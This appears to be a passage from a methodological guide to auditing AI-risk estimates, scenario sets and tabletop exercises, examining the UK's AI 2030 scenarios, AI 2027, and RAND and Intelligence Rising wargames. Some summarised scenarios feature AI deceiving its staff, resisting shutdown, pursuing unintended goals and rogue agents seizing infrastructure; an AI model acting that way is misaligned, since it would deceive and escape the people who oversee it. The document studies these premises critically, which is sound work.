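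The pseudonymous writer Froolow applied this reasoning to AI in a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Froolow took a model of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, collected people's estimates for each step and ran simulations that drew from the spread of answers. Froolow's best estimate of the risk was about 1.6 percent, well below the result of multiplying typical answers. According to the essay, we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but might live in one where it is very high.

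The mean may still be the right figure for decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1 trillion euros, and a programme that costs 2 billion would remove a tenth of the risk. In the four-step example, the mean gives an expected saving of 6.25 billion euros and the median gives 0.81 billion. An official who has to decide now, without knowing which case is true, should use the mean and pay for the programme. Using the median would ignore the worst cases, which are the reason for the programme.

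The reply is correct but incomplete, because the spread matters if the official can learn more before deciding. In the low-risk cases the programme is a waste of money, and in the worst case a far larger programme would be justified. A study that could tell these cases apart might be worth more than the programme. Reporting only the 6.25 percent or only the 0.81 hides the spread.

Correlation between the steps can matter even more. The example assumed that the probability at one step was independent of the probabilities at the others. If all four are high together or low together, perhaps because each depends on how hard AI is to control, the mean overall probability rises from 6.25 to 33 percent, even though the average for each step stays at 50 percent. The auditor therefore needs each respondent's full set of answers, as with LEAP's two-part question about AGI, because drawing each step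 separately removes any correlation.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It compares estimating the risk of particular scenarios with using Bayesian networks, and recommends no single solution. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events affect which others, with probabilities attached to each link. It can represent a cyberattack whose later stages depend on the earlier ones, while some simpler models of cyber risk, according to the paper, treat such factors as independent. Analysts can also update the network when they get new test results or incident reports.

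The networks need many probabilities as inputs. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32, one for each combination. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated estimates for such networks. A more realistic structure can therefore require more guesses than a simple chain.

The engineering methods behind these models have a longer record. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke reactor accidents into component failures, estimated the chance of each and combined them. But engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. If a model leaves out a route to catastrophe, it implicitly treats the probability of that route as zero, and varying the model's inputs will never reveal the omission.

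Regulators have not settled what makes a good model. Jackson and colleagues observe that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. A developer could meet that wording with a simple chain of steps or a large network. An auditor can use the same evidence to build a small model of whichever kind the developer didn't use, then compare the results. If the chain gives 1 percent and the network gives 10, the auditor should examine the dependence between steps before any of the individual probabilities.

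## How to audit a set of scenarios

Like a risk model, a set of scenarios doesn't show which futures its makers left out, and an auditor can't check its calibration if it has no probabilities. The auditor can still check how the writers narrowed a huge number of possible futures to a few, whether each scenario is coherent, and whether a missing one would change somebody's plan. The British scenarios for 2030, which departments use to stress-test policies, are a good example because the procedure behind them is public.

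### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the office quickly built its first set of scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts contributed.

1. The office listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important and unsettled. They were capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
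2. It described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight, and the other was an early form of AGI that can set its own goals. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2^5, or 32, combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with every other, and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13.
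4. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the office wrote a narrative for each.

The third step is part of a method called morphological analysis. An analyst lists the possible values of each factor, then records whether each pair of values from different factors could occur together in a table called the consistency matrix. The analyst then discards any combination that contains an impossible pair. This saves a lot of work when there are many factors. For example, six factors with five values each make 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

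Every step involves judgement. In the first step, the office counted AI's effect on jobs as part of the level of AI use. The combinations therefore couldn't distinguish between futures where AI is everywhere and people keep their jobs and those where they lose them.

The office itself calls the two-ended scales in the second step "unrealistically binary". Each end also combines several conditions. The low-use end, for instance, includes businesses and government ignoring the public's views on AI, so a future where people are consulted at length and decide against using AI fits neither end.

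In the third step, a few decisions can greatly reduce the number of combinations. Excluding one pair removes eight of the 32. Exclusions can overlap, but as few as four excluded pairs can leave only 13 combinations. An auditor should ask for the list of excluded pairs and the reason for each, since a single doubtful exclusion may have removed several reasonable futures.

The vote is harder to assess. Thirteen scenarios can form 1,287 sets of five, and people who vote for scenarios one at a time may choose two striking ones that are nearly the same. Asking for interesting scenarios also makes voters less likely to choose a dull but probable future.

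The office left out any largely benign future because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. Nobody had claimed that cooperation was hopeless, but a reader who took the set as a representative sample of possible futures might conclude that it was.

The published scenarios also differ somewhat from the combinations of extremes that the experts voted on, because the office added complexity back when it wrote the narratives. The AI "Wild West" scenario, for example, has a 3 for capability, which is neither extreme. The vote therefore only partly supports the published scenarios.

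### The June 2026 revision

For the new set, the Government Office for Science kept most of the original method and uncertainties. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, and moved constraints such as computing power and data into capability. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
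|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than today's. An adoption score of 1 still means that people and businesses use AI regularly, though mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy.

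Separating employment from AI adoption was a clear improvement. In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI is equally capable and businesses use it widely, but unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second. A department planning for job losses can now ask what causes the difference.

The office added the new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This largely reverses the 2023 decision to leave out favourable futures. Either choice is defensible, but both are editorial, so the share of optimistic or pessimistic scenarios in a set doesn't show how likely those outcomes are.

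Of the limits the office states, one of the most important to an auditor is that its five scenarios have no probabilities. This doesn't mean that each has a 20 percent chance. Their chances can't even be added up, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios.

Second, Augmented Growth partly conflicts with the rule that the scenarios leave out UK government policy. In that scenario, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so its government has presumably already acted. A department that tested a proposal for international standards against Augmented Growth would find much of the proposal already in place.

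Third, the office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, because more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. It acknowledges that this could be wrong if access is restricted, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. An annex lists further conditions for the high-adoption scenarios, such as AI becoming significantly cheaper than hiring a person for the same job and Britain keeping its access to foreign models. Each of these should have its own row in the premises register.

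### Looking for absent pairs

A coverage check shows which combinations a set of scenarios leaves out. The auditor takes two columns of the table at a time, treats values of 1 and 2 as low and 4 and 5 as high, and looks for four combinations: both low, both high, and one of each in either order. Six columns make 15 pairs, so there are 60 combinations to look for.

The British scenarios fill 34 of the 60 corners. Any set of five will leave gaps, although six could fill every corner if all combinations were plausible. The check can also show whether a small inconsistency matters. The office's annex on changes since 2023 gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3. If the 2 is right, the set fills 37 corners.

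Many of the gaps exist because Take-Off is the only scenario with very capable AI, so such AI appears only alongside Take-Off's other features. It is badly secured and widely used, it destroys jobs, and countries do not cooperate over it.

| Absent pair | Is it plausible? | A plan that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, low adoption | Yes, as the office acknowledges | Defences that rely on public bodies using the latest AI |
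| High capability, high security | Perhaps, though the office expects safety work to lag behind rapid progress | Rules that slow down the use of AI until it is safer |
| Wide distribution, high security | Perhaps, since open models are easier to scrutinise but harder to monitor | Restrictions on publishing models |
| High labour displacement, low adoption | Hardly, unless a few large employers use AI very intensively | Few plans |

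The first gap is the most surprising, because the 2023 set had filled it with a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. A UK government paper from October 2023 describes the scenario. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine existing tools into highly autonomous agents. A small number of fast-moving users then have an outsized impact, through attacks and accidents as well as some valuable discoveries, while the wider public is nervous about using the agents.

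In 2026 the office merged that scenario into Take-Off because both dealt with AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But unlike the earlier scenario, Take-Off has an adoption score of 4, and its leading models belong to a partnership between the US government and American companies. The merger therefore removed the future in which very capable AI is freely available and few people use it.

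The gap can affect plans. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it chose the three with a capability score of at least 3. All three score 4 or 5 for adoption, so none of them combines capable AI with low adoption.

### A small consistency matrix

This example uses only capability, adoption and labour displacement, each either low or high, to show how a premise can rule out a future. The matrix below turns the office's remarks on how the three relate into firm yes-or-no judgements.

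| | Low adoption | High adoption | Low displacement | High displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| **High capability** | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| **Low adoption** | | | Possible | Excluded |
| **High adoption** | | | Possible | Possible |

Now suppose the auditor changes one judgement, and allows high capability to occur with low adoption.

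| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Original matrix | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Survives | Survives |
| Low | Low | High | Out | Out |
| Low | High | Low | Survives | Survives |
| Low | High | High | Out | Out |
| High | Low | Low | Out | Survives |
| High | Low | High | Out | Out |
| High | High | Low | Survives | Survives |
| High | High | High | Survives | Survives |

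Four of the eight combinations remain at first, and five remain after the change. The effect grows with more uncertainties, because the restored combination reappears with each consistent arrangement of the other uncertainties.

If the auditor had instead allowed low adoption to occur with high displacement, the same four combinations would have survived, because the other two exclusions already rule out both futures with that pairing. Changing each exclusion in turn shows which ones affect the result, so it is worth doing before arguing about any of them.

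The matrix is stricter than the office's own remarks, which are heavily qualified. For example, the office thinks significant displacement would require higher adoption, but adds that even uneven adoption could displace many workers. An analyst can keep these qualifications by adding a third entry, "unlikely", and removing only the contradictory combinations.

### Writing the missing scenario

An auditor who finds a plausible gap should write the missing future down, since a pair of scores is hard to test a plan against. The restored combination might look like this:

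> By 2030 the best American AI systems outperform experts at almost every cognitive task, but the US government allows only its own agencies and a few American companies to use them. British hospitals and councils still rely on much older systems, because insurers refuse to cover autonomous AI and patients don't trust it. A criminal group abroad obtains a stolen copy of a leading system and uses it to attack the hospitals and councils.

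A scenario in which AI is highly capable, adoption is low and attackers outpace defenders would test a policy of encouraging hospitals to adopt AI-based defences against cyberattacks. The published scenarios are weaker tests of that policy. In Slow Burn, adoption is low, but defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Take-Off, the AI is extremely capable, but adoption is high. Open Frontier comes closest because attackers generally outpace defenders, but its AI is less capable and adoption is moderate.

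If the policy would fail in the missing scenario, the department has found a weakness that the original five scenarios could have hidden. If the policy would work just as well there, the gap doesn't matter for this decision, and the auditor can move on to another gap.

### The Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no factors

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off. The team also used morphological analysis to build them.

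The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, usually with a threshold. For example, the answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. Two people are more likely to agree on whether AI has passed that threshold than on where it falls on a scale from lower to higher capability. The nine questions give 512 possible combinations of answers.

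The centre also published which scenarios it excluded and why, which is a great help to an auditor. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it considered that unrealistic. It also left out futures in which anyone can download and modify powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse occurs, which it thought were plausible but less relevant to policy. Someone who saw only the finished scenarios could easily take them as evidence that powerful open models lead to disaster.

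One exclusion depends on a definition that changes. The team excluded futures that combined a "narrow" American lead with a single developer a year ahead of everyone else, unless there was an international agreement. In the list of factors, a narrow lead means that the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, but in the explanation of the exclusion, it means that the United States is at least a year ahead. The combination is contradictory under the first definition if the front-runner is American, but it is possible under the second, and the team would then have excluded a future in which one American company is a year ahead of all its rivals.

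In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the published exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped these 210 into about ten narratives, mainly through internal discussion, so most of the narrowing came from judgements about which differences mattered. The team says it chose the final scenarios both for plausibility and as diverse, thought-provoking starting points for planning.

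Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts, and their advice changed some of the results. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff between rival blocs was also possible, so the scenario now has both endings.

The team considered giving likelihoods for the scenarios but decided against it. It did publish charts, including one of the computing power used in the largest training run each year. Initial growth in that chart ranges from 2.5-fold a year in the plateau scenarios to 3.5-fold in the take-off scenarios. The team picked these rates to suit the stories, so the lines illustrate the scenarios and aren't independent evidence for them.

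The centre classed job losses and the uptake of AI as "downstream", meaning that they largely follow from other factors, and dropped both from the nine. As a result, its combinations can't vary how many people use AI separately from what AI can do. The British set has a similar gap, for a different reason.

The two projects are not fully independent, so this resemblance is not a reliable sign that capable AI is bound to spread quickly. The centre saw the British office's use of morphological analysis as support for its own choice of method, and at least two people, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both projects.

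### One detailed story

*AI 2027* instead follows one path almost month by month, with named fictional companies and AI models, before splitting into two endings. Readers remember a story like this much better than a table of scores, but they may also overestimate how likely it is.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the combination.

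The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving people a reason for it, but it was also one more thing that had to happen. The same is true of each detail in a story about AI, as in this invented example, where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened.

| Event added to the story | Its probability | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research by 2030 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
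| One American company leads its rivals by at least three months | 50 percent | 15 percent |
| A foreign government steals its best model | 40 percent | 6 percent |
| The company finds that the model has been deceiving its staff | 50 percent | 3 percent |
| A government committee votes to keep the model running | 50 percent | 1.5 percent |

Each later event is plausible, but together they make the whole story 20 times less likely than its first line. The warning behind the story could still be right. A company could lose control of its AI without the theft or the committee described here, and the chance of that happening in any way might be much higher than 1.5 percent. An official should decide which broader event the policy is meant to address and ask how likely that event is.

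*AI 2027* was written in the knowledge that its exact story was unlikely to come true, and the scenario's website explains why it was still worth writing. Working out the whole picture revealed questions and connections that would otherwise have been missed. Specific predictions also let readers judge, years later, who was right. This is a real advantage over the British scenarios, which events can hardly contradict because they have no assigned probabilities and may occur in part.

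A scenario's date is also one of its details. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explains that 2027 was the group's modal year for superhuman AI, not its median, when it published the original scenario. The mode is the single most likely year. If 2027 had a 15 percent chance and no other year had more than 10 percent, 2027 would be the mode, but there would be an 85 percent chance that superhuman AI would arrive in another year or never.

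The 2026 story reruns *AI 2027* with two main premises changed. Two American rivals are now only a month behind the leading company, and that company's most advanced AI resists its makers' attempts to shut it down. The AI Futures Project kept the dates the same because changing too much at once would make the comparison hard to interpret.

This is a sensible way to test a narrative, but it can't show which of the two changes had more effect. That would take two more versions, one with close rivals and an AI that accepts being shut down, and one with a dominant company and an AI that resists. The group also changed some smaller premises, such as how competently the US government responds. It believes the story would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, and that how fast AI improves matters more than the date. If so, the auditor should mark that speed as a premise the conclusions depend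 on, and examine the evidence for it most closely.

Organisers can also combine scenarios with forecasts. In a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, Metaculus created four scenarios for 2030, paired them with probabilistic forecasts, and asked experts which developments would push the world towards each scenario. Officials can later check a forecast of one such development, and they can use it without believing the whole scenario.

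## How to audit a tabletop exercise

The result of a tabletop exercise depends on the scenario, but also on who plays, how the facilitator responds to them and what the notetakers write down. An auditor therefore has to examine the session as well as the scenario. Outsiders can't do this for a classified exercise like the one in the Situation Room in 2022.

### How an exercise runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of RAND's "Day After AGI" games in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The game takes two hours, and players don't have to prepare.

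1. A specialist briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. The players take the roles of the president's senior national security officials. They represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate real office-holders. The facilitator plays the national security adviser.
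3. The players make their move. They discuss their aims, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.
4. The organisers supply a new event. A week has passed, and the government now knows that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.
5. The players recommend a new response.
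6. In a debrief, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also discuss how to prevent such a crisis.
7. RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions and write a report.

Many exercises also include adjudication, which means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. It hardly matters in this game, because RAND writes the second event in advance, and the AI agents spread however well the players respond at first. Fixing the event makes sessions easier to compare, but the game then can't test whether a response works. In games with adjudication, players see the consequences of their moves, but those consequences are often one person's judgement.

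### Premises before and during play

Organisers fix most of the premises before the exercise starts. Smith and colleagues told players to assume that technology, politics and security weaknesses would be much as they are today, so players could not argue that better defences would have stopped the attack. The rogue AI never communicated, which helps to explain why players wanted a better understanding of its motives.

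The organisers' questions are premises too. RAND wanted to know which issues the players found critical, which capabilities they lacked, and which response plans, or "playbooks", someone should write. A session like this will nearly always produce a list of things to build, even if existing arrangements are adequate. The series is also based on the view that the United States will probably develop its AGI policy in response to crises rather than in advance. The games therefore spend more time on response than on prevention, and the recommendations have the same emphasis. Smith and colleagues list 12 capabilities and playbooks, and none is mainly about stopping developers from losing control of an AI.

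Facilitators add premises during play when they answer a player's question or decide which comment to pursue. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Their notetakers recorded what the discussion implied as well as what players said, so the notes contain some interpretation. An auditor should ask for each dated version of the scenario, and for a recording if the players agreed to one.

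The four groups that played Robot Insurgency were also very different.

| Session | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, so a statement that "participants" wanted something does not mean officials wanted it. If sessions 3 and 4 had disagreed, nobody could have told whether the players or the changes to the scenario were responsible. A point that all four groups made is somewhat more convincing, because it came up even though both the players and the scenario varied.

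### The Infinite Potential series

Robot Insurgency belongs to RAND's *Infinite Potential* series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the Chinese AGI programme described earlier. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers games in which China exploits American anger about AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers economic disruption. RAND has also published a report that combines games from five scenarios and another on games that took place in Europe or had European scenarios.

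| Subject | Report | Games | When they took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Predd and colleagues, October 2025 | 6 | By October 2025 |
| Robot Insurgency | Smith and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 | Over two months from spring 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 | By April 2026 |
| Five scenarios | RAND, 2026 | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Europe | RAND, 2026 | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
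| Societal Warfare | RAND, 2026 | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Economic and societal impacts | RAND, 2026 | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |

The game counts in RAND's reports add up to 96, but some games may appear in more than one report. Both of the 26-game reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap. The five-scenario report also includes a European energy crisis, so some of its games could be among the 17 in the European report. If two of these reports agree, an auditor should check which games each one used before treating them as separate evidence.

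The games usually had between 10 and 16 players, but RAND analysed them in different ways. For Robot Insurgency, analysts who had watched the sessions reviewed the notes. For the report on economic and societal impacts, an internal AI tool synthesised the findings, and people then checked them for accuracy and completeness. An auditor could ask someone to analyse the notes from a few sessions without the tool and see whether that person finds the same themes.

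Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", meaning that RAND wants to identify decisions, capabilities and plans that a government might need. That is a reasonable use of games about events that may never happen. But he also writes that the team is learning how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. To learn that, RAND would need to compare sessions in which technology advances at different speeds, and it would need a way to judge which decisions were better.

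### Separating what organisers, players and authors contributed

An auditor should sort each finding by whether the organisers stipulated it in the scenario, the players said it, or the authors inferred it. RAND describes every Infinite Potential game as set in a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance. Its report on economic and societal impacts warns that disruption from AGI could "outpace every tool the government currently has". This may be true, but the games are poor evidence for it because the organisers had already assumed something very similar.

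The next table applies this test to two recommendations.

| Source of the idea | Build the ability to trace AI cyberattacks quickly | Treat public trust as a national security priority |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers stipulated | Nobody knows who attacked until a week later | China exploits anger about AI's effects on jobs and safety, then attacks AI infrastructure |
| Players said | The right response depends on who attacked | Hostile messages work because people already distrust the government and AI companies |
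| Authors inferred | The government needs to be able to analyse AI models rapidly | The government should support retraining, AI literacy and community resilience |

The players demanded attribution, or identification of the attacker, partly because the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity. But they also gave a reason that holds outside the game. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if China was responsible, but to get China's help locking down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI, and it would be very hard to do both.

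However, the players also identified responses that would make sense no matter who had attacked, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres. The game doesn't show whether money would do more good if spent on those responses or on attribution. It therefore supports looking into faster attribution, but not ranking it above the alternatives.

The recommendation on public trust has weaker support. RAND lists as a finding that hostile messages succeed because their targets are predisposed to distrust, not because the messages are convincing. Players couldn't have discovered this in the game, because they were acting as senior officials and nobody was testing messages on the public. It is the players' opinion, though research on propaganda might support it. The recommendation also assumes that retraining would reduce distrust enough to weaken a foreign campaign,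 and evidence for that would have to come from studies of actual retraining programmes. RAND does helpfully attribute the recommendations to the authors.

It also helps to count how many sessions raised each point. Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, and Smith and colleagues recommend setting up a back channel to do so. Only two groups discussed messages to the public, and only one pointed out that a rogue AI would probably compromise ordinary communications. All three points appear in the same numbered lists, so a hurried reader could assume they were equally common.

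### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Teams typically play the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses its policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then decides what happens based on the teams' scores for various kinds of power, and sometimes by rolling dice.

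For the study, three facilitators separately listed what policymakers need to know about AI's effects over the next 10 years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how their own views had changed. They then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth author, who had not run any of the games. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and written client reports on about a quarter, so the study relies heavily on memory.

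The facilitators reported several patterns in how teams raced:

- When all research was public, technology companies almost always raced to advance as fast as possible.
- In most games, governments competed by backing companies. In a large minority, they raced each other directly.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from achieving the most advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop that AI jointly, and teams often broke the agreements they made.
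- No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

The last of these is probably the most interesting, because players chose it when they had an explicit alternative. But players risk very little when they gamble with humanity in a game, so real leaders might be more careful. Some of the study's other patterns depend heavily on the game's rules and rulings.

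| Pattern | Rule or ruling that helps to produce it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Nationalising AI companies is harder in the United States than in China | Facilitators make the US team overcome extra obstacles, such as opposition in Congress |
| Teams break agreements | Facilitators privately ask each team whether it will comply or try to defect |
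| States build up military and cyber power | The designers made these forms of power ways to win |

Playing the game 43 times doesn't add evidence that its rules are realistic, though they may well be. Congress probably would resist nationalisation, for example, but the evidence for that is whatever persuaded the designers. The players' choices within the rules are more informative. Government teams could have acted early, but in most games they didn't do enough to keep up.

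Even that result may be due to the game's design. In 2023 the designers introduced a version with a "policy tree" based on research on governing advanced AI, but the study excludes games that used it. Comparing the two versions would help show whether government teams were unimaginative because the problem is hard or because they had no list of policies.

Another pattern is that China acts more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risks. This shows how the players imagine China, since most of them came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing China than Western countries.

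Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and co-wrote the paper. They had also shared lessons with each other for years, so their impressions were not independent. Players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events.

A session in Paris, reported by TIME, shows how much a facilitator can influence the story. When the US team blocked all chip exports to China, the facilitator, Gruetzemacher, announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. When no team invested in safety research, he told them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time. Eventually one team deployed an AI without knowing whether it was safe, and it wiped out humanity.

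Suppose the US team blocks chip exports in 20 games. An adjudicator who gives an invasion a 50 percent chance each time will see about 10 invasions, and one who gives it a 10 percent chance will see about two. A finding that half of the first adjudicator's games ended in an invasion would only reflect that adjudicator's opinion.

Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. That is a legitimate aim for a game that the study describes as primarily educational. But if designers build a game to convey urgency, its results can't independently show that the urgency is justified. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overlooks this when it reports that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

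### Tsunami

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how countries treat one another as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies, rather than about one government's response to a sudden crisis. The countries also deal with economic, military and cultural problems at the same time. RAND presents the game as a source of insight into how national leaders make decisions, but an auditor should read it as showing how the players think leaders would decide.

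Tsunami is closer in subject to Intelligence Rising, but a different organisation produced it. If players in both games tended to race, that would therefore be better evidence than another 43 games of either one. Both games assume that AGI or something like it can arrive, so similar results would not support that premise.

### Do wargame results replicate?

There is little research on whether a wargame gives the same results when someone else runs it. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, a review of the academic literature, found few papers and no universal method of analysis, which makes results hard to reproduce. Organisers also rarely repeat a game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions, so they have little to compare. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, add that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted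 advances in social science.

Some researchers now run wargames as experiments. *Evidence of the unthinkable* tests whether having certain nuclear weapons, such as precise, low-yield ones, changes how likely players are to use nuclear weapons. It compares many games in which players had these weapons with games in which they didn't. The researchers then made the same comparison in a survey, which helps to show whether playing a game changes people's answers. Organisers of AI exercises could borrow both methods.

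### Five checks

The most useful check is to rerun the exercise with the same roles and one premise changed. A rerun of Robot Insurgency, for example, could have human criminals cause the same damage that the AI agents did. If players still asked for backup systems and faster attribution, those would be sensible precautions against cyberattacks in general, not lessons about AGI. RAND is considering similar changes for future runs, in which players could attribute the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.

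Organisers should also rotate adjudicators, so that one person's opinions don't decide every game. An easier test is to give several adjudicators the same written move, such as a ban on chip exports, and ask each of them privately for the odds of every outcome. If their answers for the same outcome range from 10 to 50 percent, the report should give each adjudicator's results separately.

Recording predictions before play shows what people already believed. Suppose nine of 12 players list attribution among their top needs before the briefing, and 10 do so after the game. The organisers could truthfully report that 10 of 12 players wanted it, but the game changed at most a few minds. Representative McCaul's remarks before the CSIS exercise show why this matters. Organisers should also write down in advance what they expect to recommend. If the final report matches their list, auditors should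 check whether the organisers overlooked players' objections.

Organisers can test whether a recommendation depends on who attends by running the same scenario with different groups, such as officials, company engineers and local emergency managers. Ideally, participants include people who reject the main premise, such as those who don't expect AGI soon.

Finally, people who had no part in the exercise should code the notes by sorting the players' comments into categories. Suppose two outsiders read 100 comments, each decides that 70 of them ask for a new capability, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 70 at random, they would have agreed on 58 on average. Their agreement therefore exceeds chance by 22 comments out of a possible 42, or 52 percent, which suggests that the category needs a clearer definition. The coders should work from recordings where possible, since notetakers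 may have mixed their own inferences with what players said.

### A trial with eight sessions

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the recommendation for a back channel with China depends on the attacker being a rogue AI. In four of eight sessions, AI agents carry out the attack. In the other four, a criminal gang that nobody can locate does the same damage.

The auditor recruits 96 people and randomly assigns them to eight sessions of 12. Two facilitators run four sessions each, and the auditor draws lots to decide which two of each facilitator's sessions include the rogue AI. Outsiders judge from the recordings whether each group recommended a back channel. The sample size for this comparison is eight, not 96, because players in the same room influence each other.

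For each facilitator, there are six ways to choose two sessions out of four, which makes 36 possible draws. If the attacker's identity didn't affect the players, each group would have recommended the same thing whichever premise it got. The auditor can therefore count how many of the 36 draws would have produced a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

| Rogue AI sessions that recommend the channel | Criminal gang sessions that recommend it | Chance of a difference this large if the premise has no effect |
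|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5.6 percent |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 17 percent |
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50 percent |

Only a complete split is fairly good evidence that the premise matters. A result of three to one is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference that large half the time.

Before play begins, the auditor must also choose which recommendation to check. If the auditor checked 12 unrelated recommendations, the number Smith and colleagues list, the probability that at least one would split completely by chance could be as high as 50 percent.

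A complete split would suggest that players like these recommend the channel because of the rogue AI. The case for the channel would then depend on how likely a rogue AI is and whether the channel would work, and the trial measures neither. The split also wouldn't show that serving officials would recommend the channel.

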